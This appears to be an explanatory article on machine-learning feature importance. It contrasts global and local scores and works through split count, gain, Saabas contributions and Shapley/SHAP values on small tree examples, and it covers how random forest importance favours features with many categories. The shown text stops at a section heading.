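# Global and Local Feature Importance: What Split Counts, Shuffling and Ablation Can and Cannot Say About One Prediction

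## Two questions about a model: what it relies on overall, and what produced this prediction

Feature importance scores measure how much a predictive model depends on each of its inputs. Statisticians and machine-learning engineers use them to learn either which inputs matter to a model across a whole population of cases or why it gave a particular output for one person. Software packages often draw both kinds of score as bar charts, but they are different quantities and can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

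A predictive model is a rule that turns known facts about a case into a guess at an unknown one. The known facts are called features, such as a patient's age, the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a word in an email, and the unknown fact is the outcome. An algorithm fits the rule to a dataset of past cases for which people recorded both. To find the model's error, engineers compare its predictions with the recorded outcomes, preferably for cases not used in the fitting. A common measure for numerical outcomes is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of bicycle rentals recorded on 731 days, with 12 features such as temperature, wind speed and day of the week. The square root of the model's mean squared error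 on new days was 623 rentals.

Their model was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree is a branching chart of questions, each about one feature ("is it warmer than 15 degrees?"). Each question is a split, because it divides the cases into groups. A case follows its answers down the chart to an end point, or leaf, and the number in the leaf is the prediction. Usually that number is the average outcome of the past cases that ended there. An invented tree for bicycle rentals could split first on temperature and then on rain, which gives four leaves:

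| | Wet day | Dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Warm day | 3,000 | 6,000 |

Global importance is one score per feature for a whole model over a whole dataset. A local contribution is the part of one prediction that a method credits to one feature's value. It has a sign because a value can raise or lower a prediction. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) make the same distinction between "global" and "individualized" importance in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*.

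### A linear model with one rare feature

The two quantities come apart even in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Take

f = 2·x1 + 10·x2

where x1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and x2 is 1 for one person in a hundred and 0 for everyone else. Let the two features be independent.

One established global score is the share of the output's variance that a feature accounts for. The variance is the average squared distance of the output from its mean. The term 2·x1 has variance 2² × 3² = 36, and the term 10·x2 has variance 10² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99. So x1 accounts for about 97 percent of the output's variance and x2 for less than 3 percent.

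For a person with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the model predicts 10, against an average prediction of 0.1. In a linear model, a feature's local contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) also calls this situational importance. Here x1, which has 97 percent of the global importance, contributes 2 × (0 − 0) = 0, and x2 contributes 10 × (1 − 0.01) = 9.9.

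A feature's local contributions always average to zero over everybody because the positive and negative ones cancel. The average of their squares equals the feature's global score, which gives the variances above, 36 and 0.99. Squaring removes the sign, so someone with x1 = 3, whose contribution is +6, and someone with x1 = −3, whose contribution is −6, both add 36 to the global sum. Averaging then combines size with frequency and discards which person each contribution belonged to. A score of 0.99 can come from a contribution of 9.9 for one person in a hundred, as here, or from a shift of about 1 up or down for everyone.

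Popular software averages the absolute values of the contributions, which still gives the rare feature, x2, a low score of about 0.2. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) proposes looking at other summaries as well, such as the range between the largest and smallest contribution. For x2 the range is 10, so a developer would know that the feature has a large effect on somebody's prediction, but not whose.

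The same pattern appears in medical data. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) modeled the risk of death for 14,407 Americans from 79 features. Many blood and urine measurements had low global importance but large effects on the predicted risk for the few people whose values were far out of range. Nearly all of these large effects raised the risk, which a ranking that ignores the direction of effects cannot show.

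### Error, output and world

Scores differ in what they measure as well as in scope, and people easily confuse the model's error, the model's output, and the relation between a feature and the outcome in the world.

The variance shares and local contributions above describe only the model's output, so an analyst can compute them without knowing any true outcomes. Error-based scores require the true outcomes because they measure how much worse the predictions become when the model loses a feature. Suppose the outcome actually equals 2·x1 plus random noise, so x2 has no relation to it, and the model's 10·x2 term is a fitting error. The output score of x2 is still 0.99, and x2 still makes the prediction far too high for the person with x2 = 1. But replacing x2 with its average for everyone lowers the mean squared error by 0.99, so the error-based score of x2 is −0.99.

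A feature can also have a positive error-based score without any link to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that subtracts one feature from an exact copy of itself, so it always predicts 0, for an outcome unrelated to either. Shuffling one of the two columns among the cases breaks the match and raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3, so the shuffled feature gets a score of 2. The score correctly measures how much shuffling increases the model's error, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence of a link to the outcome. The paper on the R package *xplainfi* (2026) concludes more generally that error-based scores measure a model's reliance on a feature under one particular way of removing it, which differs from statistical dependence in the data.

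Both global and local methods can score features either by their predictiveness or by the sensitivity of the output. LossSHAP, an older method, already divides the error of a single prediction among the features, so the claim looks too strong when *Rule of Thumb* (2026) presents its own method as the only local one that scores features by predictiveness. Lundberg and colleagues used such a division to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error, but the part of the error credited to the room 6 feature changed visibly.

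Questions about the world require even more care, because a model is only one of many that could fit the same facts. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) describes two regression models trained on duplicate features, such as height in centimeters and height in inches. The models make identical predictions, but one can put all its weight on one copy while the other splits the weight equally, even though both copies carry the same information about the world.

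The right answer depends on the use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Scores that spread credit to correlated genes recovered more of the 40 than scores that credited only the genes in the model. The first kind of score is more useful to a biologist, but it would be a poor account of what the model computes because it also credits genes the model doesn't use.

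A feature can also be related to an outcome in more than one way. A doctor may ask whether a blood marker is associated with a disease at all, or whether it adds anything once the other markers are known, and no single score answers both questions. Causal questions are a third kind, such as the example in Verdinelli and Wasserman's *Feature Importance* (2023) of how the outcome would have changed if Mary had been five years younger. Harel and colleagues show how an importance score can mislead about causes. In their example, smoking causes cancer and also makes people chew gum, doctors recommend gum for earache, and the data contain no record of smoking. A model with gum and earache as features will give earache some importance, even though earaches have nothing to do with cancer, because a gum chewer without an earache is more likely to be a smoker.

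### What "without this feature" means

Many scores compare how a model behaves with and without a feature. Most models cannot run with an input missing, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, so the analyst has to substitute a value, average over many substitutes, or fit a new model without the feature. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) fits a new model and compares its accuracy with the original's. Ablation fixes an input or an internal part of a trained model at a set value, often zero. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 published methods that remove features in some way, with replacements ranging from zeros and gray pixels to blurred patches and values drawn from other examples.

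A feature's contribution to a prediction depends on what replaces its value, even when the model and the day stay the same. On a warm, dry day the bicycle tree predicts 6,000 rentals. If the temperature is changed to "cold", the prediction drops to 2,000, so warmth seems to add 4,000 rentals. Averaging the predictions over the temperatures of all days, half of them warm, gives 4,000, so warmth adds 2,000. But if warm days tend to be dry, so that 80 percent of dry days are warm, averaging over only the dry days gives 5,200, and warmth adds 800. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of local attribution methods that none is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the reference point along with the scores.

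### The Shapley value

A feature's effect can also depend on the other features. In the tree, a dry day adds 1,000 rentals to the prediction when it is cold and 3,000 when it is warm. Because of this interaction, it is unclear how much of the 6,000 is due to dryness and how much to warmth. The most popular answer uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players.

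Let v(S) be the average prediction when only the features in the set S are known, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins the known features. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the formula amounts to this: reveal the features one by one, note how far the prediction moves when i appears, and average over all orders.

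Two features can be revealed in only two orders. If the four kinds of day are equally common, the average prediction is 3,000 when neither feature is known. For the same warm, dry day, it is 4,500 when only the warmth is known, 4,000 when only the dryness is known, and 6,000 when both are known.

| Order of revealing | Change from warmth | Change from dryness |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth first | 1,500 | 1,500 |
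| Dryness first | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1,750 | 1,250 |

The two values add up to 3,000, which is the prediction of 6,000 minus the average of 3,000. Shapley values add up to this difference for every model and every case. A feature that never changes the prediction, whatever else is known, gets zero, and two features that always have equal effects get equal values. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, that feature's value cannot fall, a property called consistency. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once we fix what it means for a feature to be missing, no other way of writing a prediction as a sum of feature contributions has all the properties they required. They named the resulting family of methods SHAP. In a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the coefficient times the distance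 from the mean, so the 0 and 9.9 in the earlier example are Shapley values.

The uniqueness is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the Shapley values depend on the choice of v. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, then computed Shapley values in two ways. Although the model never used body mass index, the feature got zero credit only when the averaging ignored correlations, and it got some credit when the averaging took them into account.

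The Shapley formula can give global or local scores, depending on what v(S) measures. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) obtains a global score by defining v(S) as the reduction in error over a dataset. If v(S) is the share of variance explained, the Shapley values are percentages of the total. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) argues that their meaning is much less clear for a single prediction, because positive and negative changes can cancel and leave an influential feature with a value near zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman question whether a global score should count a feature's behavior in every poor submodel. They prefer a version of LOCO, whose plain form is easy to interpret as the rise in error when the feature is removed.

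### What global scores were built for

A hospital needs to know that rise in error when it decides whether to keep paying for a blood test. People use global scores mainly to choose variables in this way and to summarize models with too many parts to read, such as a forest of a thousand trees. Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers who work with interpretability tools, and all ten used global rankings. They used them to check whether a model relied on reasonable features, to decide which features to study more closely, and to explain the model to colleagues. Some already knew that the ranking hides rare features with a large influence.

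For tree-based models, two of these scores come directly from the splits. Gain is the total reduction in error from a feature's splits, an idea that Leo Breiman and his co-authors introduced in 1984. Split count is the number of times the trees split on the feature.

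## Two small trees for fever and cough: split count and gain

A reader can work out split count and gain by hand for a tree with four leaves, then compare them with what the tree does. Lundberg and colleagues drew two such trees for their 2018 paper. Each predicts a disease risk score from two symptoms, fever and cough. The four possible patients are equally common, and the recorded outcomes match the predictions exactly.

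| Patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 90 |
| Cough only | 0 | 10 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Model A raises the risk by 80, but only when a patient has both fever and cough. Model B does the same and adds 10 whenever there is a cough. Cough therefore matters more in B, where it adds 10 instead of 0 for a patient without fever, and 90 instead of 80 for a patient with fever. Fever has the same effect in both models, adding 0 without a cough and 80 with one. One would expect cough to score higher in B than in A, and higher than fever in B, but split count and gain both give it a lower score in each comparison.

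### Counting splits and adding up gains

Split count is based on the idea that the algorithm chooses the most informative split it can find at each step, so a feature it chooses often is probably important.

Gain also takes into account how much each split achieves. Let I be the impurity of a group of cases, which for numerical outcomes is their variance. A split v divides N_v of the N cases in the dataset into a left group of N_L cases and a right group of N_R cases, and it reduces the impurity by

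r(v) = (N_v / N) · I(v) − (N_L / N) · I(left) − (N_R / N) · I(right)

The gain of feature j is the sum of r(v) over all splits that use j. When the outcome is a category, such as ill or healthy, random forests usually replace the variance with the Gini impurity, the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group belong to different categories.

The 1984 definition by Breiman and his co-authors covered single trees. In 2001 one of the co-authors, Jerome Friedman, extended it to boosted ensembles by averaging the score over the trees. Boosted ensembles build trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the ones before it. Lundberg and colleagues describe the motivation for gain as largely heuristic.

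If a split divides a group into two equal halves with average outcomes a and b, the variance within the group falls by ((a − b) / 2)².

Model A splits on fever first. Patients without fever average 0 and patients with fever average 40, so the split on fever has a gain of 20² = 400. The tree then splits both groups on cough. Among patients with fever, this separates 0 from 80 and reduces the variance by 40² = 1,600. Only half of the patients are in this group, so the split adds 800 to cough's gain. The split among patients without fever doesn't reduce the variance, so cough's total gain is 800.

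Model B splits on cough first. The averages are 0 without a cough and 50 with one, so cough's gain is 25² = 625. The tree then splits both groups on fever. Among the patients with a cough, this separates 10 from 90, a gain of 40² = 1,600 within that group. Those patients are half of the total, so fever's gain is 800.

| | Model A (fever first) | Model B (cough first) |
|---|---|---|
| Split count of fever | 1 | 2 |
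| Split count of cough | 2 | 1 |
| Gain of fever | 400 | 800 |
| Gain of cough | 800 | 625 |

Cough became more influential, but its split count fell from 2 to 1 and its gain fell from 800 to 625. Fever's effect did not change, but its gain doubled. Split count and gain therefore lack the consistency of Shapley values. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that neither reliably measures global importance, because a feature with a high score may matter less than one with a lower score.

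### Why the order of splits changes the credit

The variance of the outcomes in model A is 1,200. Fever and cough each account for 400 on their own. The last 400 comes from their interaction, since fever and cough together raise the risk by more than the sum of what each does on average. A tree can only capture the interaction once it has split on both symptoms, so the whole 400 goes to whichever symptom it splits on second. Model A splits on cough second, so cough gets 400 + 400 = 800.

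In model B, cough alone accounts for 625 of the variance, fever alone for 400, and the interaction again for 400. The algorithm splits on cough first because that removes more variance than a first split on fever. Fever now comes second and gets 800, its own 400 plus the 400 for the interaction. Cough's extra influence moved it to the top of the tree, so it no longer gets credit for the interaction.

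The predictions do not depend on this order. If we redraw model B with fever at the top, without changing any prediction, cough's gain becomes 1,025 and fever's 400. Gain describes how a particular tree reached its predictions, and another tree that computes the same function can reverse the ranking. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, which contains the first version of the example, point out that such scores are based only on the order in which the tree happens to split. Averaging over both orders gives each symptom 600 in model A, and gives cough 825 and fever 600 in model B. These averages are Shapley values for the explained variance, and cough's rises from model A to model B, as it should.

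The first of several duplicate features has the advantage. In *On the Trustworthiness of Tree Ensemble Explainability Methods*, Yasodhara, Asgarian and colleagues (2021) simulated 1,000 cases with ten redundant features that predicted the outcome equally well. They trained XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, 30 times with different random seeds. The first column got all the importance each time, because the other nine added nothing after a split on one copy. The pattern weakened when the researchers shuffled the column order.

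The fall in cough's split count has a more trivial cause. In each tree, one of the two lower splits separates patients who all have a prediction of 0. Lundberg and colleagues explain that the training algorithm kept this split because of some very small values, which they rounded to zero. A split count gives this nearly useless split the same weight as the one that separates 0 from 80. Without the nearly useless split, each symptom would have a count of 1 in both models, and the score would not reflect the extra influence of cough.

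### What current software returns

Users often see one of these scores without having chosen it. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists split count, called "weight", as the default for the function get_score. But XGBoost's other Python interface, modeled on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives gain by default, as MLJAR's *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python* explains. XGBoost uses "gain" for the average per split and "total_gain" for the sum. XGBoost's R reference page describes a table that shows each feature's share of the total gain next to its share of the splits.

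LightGBM, another library for boosted trees, defaults to split count in its scikit-learn-style interface and offers total gain as an option. Scikit-learn's random forests return the decrease in impurity averaged over the trees, and the documentation warns that this measure can be misleading for features with many unique values.

| Software | Call | Default score |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (Python) | get_score | Split count |
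| XGBoost (Python) | feature_importances_ | Average gain per split |
| XGBoost (R) | xgb.importance | Share of total gain, with other scores alongside |
| LightGBM (Python) | feature_importances_ | Split count |
| scikit-learn forests | feature_importances_ | Total gain, averaged over trees |

The choice would reverse the ranking in model B. Fever leads by 2 to 1 on split count, but cough leads by 625 to 400 on average gain per split. The second ranking is right only by luck, because fever's total gain of 800 is divided by two splits, one of which is nearly useless. If the algorithm had removed that split, fever's average would be 800 and fever would lead again.

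Differences like this confuse people. In *impurity criterion in gradient boosted regression trees*, Lyashevska (2017) asked scikit-learn's mailing list about two boosted models, one fitted in R and one in Python. The models seemed fairly similar, but their importance plots were "rather distinct", and she suspected the two programs calculated the reduction differently.

### Following one patient down the tree

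A patient with a fever and a cough who gets a score of 90 from model B may want to know how much each symptom contributed. The gains of 800 and 625 don't show this, because they are in squared units, have no sign and are the same for every patient.

Ando Saabas proposed a local version of gain in a blog post in 2014. It follows one case down the tree and records the average prediction at each step. Whenever the average changes, the method credits the change to the feature that the tree has just split on:

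contribution of i = Σ [ average after the split − average before the split ]

where the sum runs over the splits on feature i along this one path. For an ensemble whose output is the sum of its trees, the contributions from all the trees are added up.

In model B, the average over all patients is 25. The split on cough puts the patient in a group with an average of 50, so cough gets 25. The split on fever then brings the prediction to 90, so fever gets 40. The two contributions correctly add up to 65, the difference between 90 and 25, but fever's contribution is larger even though cough has the larger effect in this model. In model A, the same patient goes from 20 to 40 to 80, which gives fever 20 and cough 40. Cough's contribution therefore falls from 40 in model A to 25 in model B, although its influence is greater in model B, so Saabas's method is inconsistent in the same way as gain.

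A symptom's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over both orders in which we could learn the two symptoms. In model B the average prediction is 50 if we know only that the patient has a cough, and 45 if we know only about the fever. Cough adds 25 when it comes first and 90 − 45 = 45 when it comes second, which averages to 35. Fever adds 20 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, which averages to 30. Both symptoms get 30 in model A, so cough's contribution is 5 higher in model B and fever's is the same.

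The two methods differ only in how they divide the interaction between the features. For this patient, cough alone adds 25 to the prediction, fever alone adds 20, and their interaction adds another 20. Saabas's method assigns the whole interaction to fever because the tree splits on fever second, while the Shapley values assign 10 to each feature. Lundberg and colleagues also define SHAP interaction values, which keep the interaction separate so a user can see the 25, the 20 and the shared 20. XGBoost can return these values for any prediction.

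The contributions for all four patients in model B are as follows.

| Patient | Prediction | Cough (Saabas) | Fever (Saabas) | Cough (Shapley) | Fever (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 90 | +25 | +40 | +35 | +30 |
| Cough only | 10 | +25 | −40 | +15 | −30 |
| Fever only | 0 | −25 | 0 | −35 | +10 |
| Neither | 0 | −25 | 0 | −15 | −10 |
| Average size | | 25 | 20 | 25 | 20 |

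Fever's Shapley values are +30, +10, −10 and −30, and no single score for fever can express all four. Even a score that correctly ranks cough above fever for the model as a whole would give the wrong order for the patient with only a cough, because the absence of fever (−30) affects that patient's prediction more than the cough does (+15).

In the third row, the Shapley values give fever +10 for the patient without a cough, even though the model would still predict 0 if this patient had no fever. The credit comes from the order in which fever is revealed before cough.

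### How people divide the credit

Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to divide the credit between fever and cough. The participants did not need to know anything about machine learning. They saw the tree from model A, described as a model of disease risk, and were told that the risk for a person with both symptoms had risen from 20 to 80. They could divide the 60 points however they liked.

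The most common answer was 30 each, the same as the Shapley values. A smaller group gave more to fever, the first split, and an even smaller group gave more to cough, as Saabas's method does. The result counts against Saabas's division of 20 and 40, but it is weak support for the Shapley formula in particular. The two symptoms play identical roles in model A, so any rule that treats them alike gives 30 each, and a person could get the same answer by dividing the total by two without studying the tree. Model B would have been a harder test because its Shapley values are unequal, at 35 and 30.

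### Global and local scores on airline tweets

In a second experiment, Lundberg and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to find the most influential feature in one prediction. They trained XGBoost on 11,712 tweets about airlines, with 1,686 features for the words in them, to predict how positive each tweet was. For each of 2,928 other tweets, they used each method to pick the feature that had lowered the prediction most. They then replaced this feature's value with its value in a random training tweet and recorded how much the prediction rose.

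Shapley values produced the largest total rise. The global scores were at a disadvantage because they give the same word for every tweet. Gain and permutation importance ranked "thank" highest, and its absence can make a tweet look less friendly. Split count ranked "to" highest. The researchers helped the global scores by replacing the top word only where this would probably raise the prediction. The test does favor Shapley values somewhat over other local methods, because replacing a feature with a random value is close to how they treat an unknown feature. But split count would be at a disadvantage even without this bias, because it selects "to" for thousands of different complaints.

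### How much Saabas's inconsistency matters in practice

The fever and cough trees show that Saabas's method can go wrong, but not how often it does. Loecher and Qi (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, compared the method with Shapley values on 164 public classification datasets. For each feature in each dataset, they calculated the correlation between the two methods' contributions across cases. The correlations were extremely high for random forests and very strong for boosted trees. Since Saabas's method takes orders of magnitude less computation, they see it as a serious alternative to Shapley values.

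The two fever and cough trees suggest why Saabas's method might come so close to Shapley values in forests. Suppose half the trees in a forest compute model B with cough at the top and the other half compute it with fever at the top. For the patient with both symptoms, Saabas's method gives cough 25 in half of the trees and 45 in the other half. The average is 35, which is the Shapley value. Random forests vary the order of splits by offering each split only a random selection of the features, so averaging over many trees partly substitutes for averaging over orders.

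Saabas's contributions can correlate highly with the Shapley values for each feature and still put the features in the wrong order for one patient. Across the four patients in model B, the correlation is about 0.93 for cough and 0.95 for fever, yet the two methods disagree about which symptom mattered more for the patient with both. Someone who wants the main reason for one prediction needs the features ranked correctly within that case, and correlations across cases do not measure this directly.

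The methods also differed on a medical dataset. Lundberg and Lee used 200 groups of genes to predict the cognitive scores of 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study, then clustered the participants by how much each gene group contributed to their predictions. Clusters based on Shapley values matched the cognitive scores better than clusters based on Saabas's method. Clusters based on the raw gene data did no better than random ones.

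### Tree SHAP: exact values without trying every combination

Shapley values were long impractical for large models because the formula requires the average prediction for every set of known features. A model with M features has 2^M such sets, or about 10^30 for 100 features. If the model has T trees with up to L leaves each, the direct calculation takes time proportional to T · L · 2^M.

Tree SHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, uses the structure of trees. Its first part is a quick way to estimate the average prediction when only some features are known. It starts at the top of the tree and, at each split on a known feature, follows the branch that fits the case. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. If a patient in model B has a fever and the cough is unknown, this gives half of 0 plus half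 of 90, or 45, as above.

Repeating the walk for every set would still take far too long. Tree SHAP instead goes through the tree once and tracks the proportion of all sets that would reach each branch. It does this separately for each set size, because the Shapley formula gives sets of different sizes different weights. Only the features along the path to a leaf can affect the result at that leaf, so it tracks at most D features, where D is the depth of the tree. The time is then proportional to T · L · D². Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. XGBoost and LightGBM can both return SHAP values for each prediction.

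"Exact" here means exact for the averages the walk produces. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues note in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) that these averages match the average over the other features' values when the features are independent. When features are correlated, the walk's averages are only an approximation, and the result can depend on how the tree is laid out.

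Karczmarz and colleagues also found a faster algorithm for the same values, whose running time is proportional to T · L · D, and showed that rounding errors can build up in deep trees. In an artificial example, the errors would swamp the result at a depth of about 50. In one model with trees only 4 levels deep, different implementations gave different orders for the top ten features. Karczmarz and colleagues recommend Banzhaf values, which give every set of known features the same weight. These are faster to compute, less sensitive to rounding, and ranked features almost the same way as Shapley values in the four datasets tested, but they do not generally add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

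### Averaging local values into a global score

Once local values could be computed fast enough for a whole dataset, they could also be used to rank features globally. The usual score is the mean absolute SHAP value, the average size of a feature's Shapley values over all cases. This score is 20 for both symptoms in model A. In model B, where cough has more influence, it rises to 25 for cough and stays at 20 for fever, so the ranking is correct.

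The bottom row of the table for model B shows that Saabas's contributions have the same averages, 25 and 20, even though they were misleading for the patient with both symptoms. In this example, averaging corrects the ranking. Karczmarz and colleagues proved more generally that, for yes-or-no features, every way of weighting the sets of known features gives the same mean absolute value if all combinations are equally common and each feature always pushes the prediction in the same direction. That value is half the average difference the feature makes. Cough adds 10 or 90, which is 50 on average, so its value is 25. Real data rarely meet these conditions, but Loecher and Qi also found little difference between the global scores from Saabas's method and SHAP. When they retrained models on random subsets of the features, the total importance of a subset predicted the new model's error almost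 equally well with either method.

It is less clear whether mean absolute SHAP improves on gain outside such examples. Yasodhara and colleagues simulated outcomes from five features with known coefficients, trained XGBoost 50 times and checked whether each score ranked the feature with the largest coefficient first. Gain did so in 44 percent of runs and mean absolute SHAP in 50 percent, although the models predicted well.

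Those figures make both scores look worse than they are, because coefficient size was an unfair standard. Some features were continuous, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and others were yes-or-no. A coefficient of 8 on a continuous feature typically moves the outcome 2 away from its average. A coefficient of 5 on a feature that is "yes" half the time moves it by 2.5, so a good score should rank the feature with the smaller coefficient first.

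Yasodhara and colleagues also measured how much the rankings changed when they retrained a model with different settings that barely changed its predictions. On data about forest fires in Portugal, the correlation between the old and new rankings was about 0.9 for SHAP and 0.6 for gain. SHAP's advantage was clearest with XGBoost and mostly disappeared with random forests and another version of boosting. When they added noise to the inputs, both scores became unstable.

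Rare features with large effects are a problem for this average in real data too. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains, the profits from selling assets, ranked third by mean absolute SHAP, with a score of 0.73, but were among the three most influential features for only 20 percent of people. Weekly working hours scored 0.43 and were in the top three for 34 percent. Capital losses ranked eighth by the mean but second by the range of their contributions, because a few people had extremely high losses.

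In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues proposed addressing this with a plot that ranks features by the same score but shows a separate dot for every person. Okeson and colleagues gave seven developers such plots along with the usual ranking, and most still described the model in terms of the few features at the top. They became less certain when they saw three more rankings based on other summaries. One developer then looked more closely at blood pressure in a medical dataset and found a group of patients with implausible diastolic readings below 20, which probably came from missing or mistyped values. The developers' most common worry was that comparing several rankings would take too long.

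## A forest grown on pure noise: why tree scores favor features with many values

The outcomes in the fever and cough example contained no noise, so every useful split reflected a real effect of a symptom. In real data some patterns arise by chance, and trees split on those too. Features with many values produce more chance patterns than features with few, so they get higher split counts and gains even when they are unrelated to the outcome.

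A random forest grows each tree on a slightly different "bootstrap sample" of the data. For a dataset of 120 cases, the algorithm picks a case at random 120 times, putting it back each time. Some cases appear several times in the sample, and about 37 percent never appear. Engineers can test the tree on these missing cases, which are called its out-of-bag cases. In forests that predict a category, the algorithm usually keeps splitting the sample until each leaf contains only one kind of outcome.

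### Five useless features

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007), Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues simulated 120 cases with a random yes/no outcome and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. They repeated this 1,000 times, each time growing a forest with randomForest, the R version of Leo Breiman's original method. Since all five features were equally useless, they should have received equal scores.

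Features with more categories had higher split counts. Gini importance, the name for gain in such forests, was even more strongly biased toward the continuous feature and those with many categories. Permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled, averaged close to zero for all five features, but it varied most from run to run for the feature with 20 categories. This feature could therefore get a large score by chance in a single dataset.

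In a second study, the two-category feature carried information. In the strongest version, the outcome was "yes" for 30 percent of cases in one category and 70 percent in the other. Neither split count nor Gini importance could identify this feature, and its average Gini importance was only slightly higher than when it was uninformative. Permutation importance ranked it first in 96 percent of runs. When the rates were 45 and 55 percent, permutation importance ranked it first in only 23 percent of runs, barely above the 20 percent expected from picking one of the five features at random.

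### More possible splits, more lucky ones

A two-way split sends each category to the left or to the right. With k categories there are 2^(k − 1) − 1 ways to do this, which gives 1 possible split for 2 categories, 7 for 4, 511 for 10 and 524,287 for 20. A continuous feature with 120 different values allows 119 splits, one between each pair of neighboring values. The algorithm compares features by their best split, so a feature with more possible splits tends to score better by chance.

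Most of the 524,287 splits are nearly identical to others, so they are far from independent tries, but a rough calculation shows that they still help a useless feature a lot. Each of the 20 categories contains about six cases. As with six coin tosses, the share of "yes" cases in a category differs from one half by about 16 percentage points on average. The algorithm can put the categories with many "yes" cases on one side and those with few on the other, which gives groups with about 66 and 34 percent "yes". This split reduces the variance of 0.25 by 0.16² = 0.026, or about 10 percent. A useless two-category feature allows only one split, into two groups of about 60 cases. Chance differences are smaller in these larger groups, so the split removes less than 1 percent of the variance on average.

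Noise in a feature with many categories can score higher than a real effect in a feature with few. If the share of "yes" is 40 percent in one category of the two-category feature and 60 percent in the other, splitting on it removes only 4 percent of the variance, so the 20-category feature usually scores higher by chance. If the shares are 30 and 70 percent, the split removes 16 percent of the variance and usually scores higher than the noise.

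Gini importance fails even then, because the tree keeps splitting on useless features after it has used the informative one. A tree with pure leaves has removed all the impurity, so the gains of its features add up to 100 percent even if the outcomes are coin tosses. The split on the informative feature removes 16 percent, and the tree cannot use that feature again in either branch. The four useless features share the other 84 percent, an average of 21 percent each. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) likewise finds that the bias is worse in deep trees with small leaves.

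Permutation importance does not have this problem, because it uses out-of-bag cases, where chance patterns from the training cases don't help. Shuffling a useless feature raises accuracy about as often as it lowers it. But the trees split on the 20-category feature more often and closer to the top, so shuffling it changes more predictions and can move the score further from zero in either direction.

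Irrelevant properties other than the number of categories also affect the score. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) point out in *The revival of the Gini importance?* that Gini importance favors common genetic variants over rare ones with the same number of categories.

Drawing cases with replacement adds a smaller bias. Strobl and colleagues isolated it with a standard statistical test of whether a feature is related to the outcome. The test correctly found no relation in the original random data, but it tended to find one in bootstrap samples of the same data, especially for features with many categories. Suppose a category contains three "yes" and three "no" cases. If the draw leaves out two "no" cases and includes one "yes" case twice, the share of "yes" rises from 50 to 80 percent. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the bootstrap sample grows with it. The effect disappears if the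 algorithm draws a smaller sample without replacement.

### Changing the trees

Strobl and colleagues recommended using forests of conditional inference trees instead. At each split, the algorithm first tests how strongly each feature is related to the outcome, then chooses the feature whose relation is least likely to be due to chance. The test accounts for the number of categories, so a feature with 524,287 possible splits no longer has an advantage.

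This change was not enough by itself, since features with many categories still had higher split counts when the trees used bootstrap samples. When each tree instead used 63.2 percent of the cases, drawn without replacement, the five useless features had equally low split counts. Permutation importance also found the informative feature more often:

| Share of "yes" in the two categories | Original forest | Conditional inference forest with subsampling |
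|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 23% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 77% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 96% | 99% |

The new forest also predicted better. In the strongest version, it was wrong for 34 percent of new cases, compared with 40 percent for the original forest and 30 percent for the best possible rule. So part of the problem was in the original model, which was using noise to make predictions. The new forest's main disadvantage was speed. On an RNA editing dataset of 876 cases, it took 4.82 seconds, compared with 0.18 for the original.

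### Correcting the score

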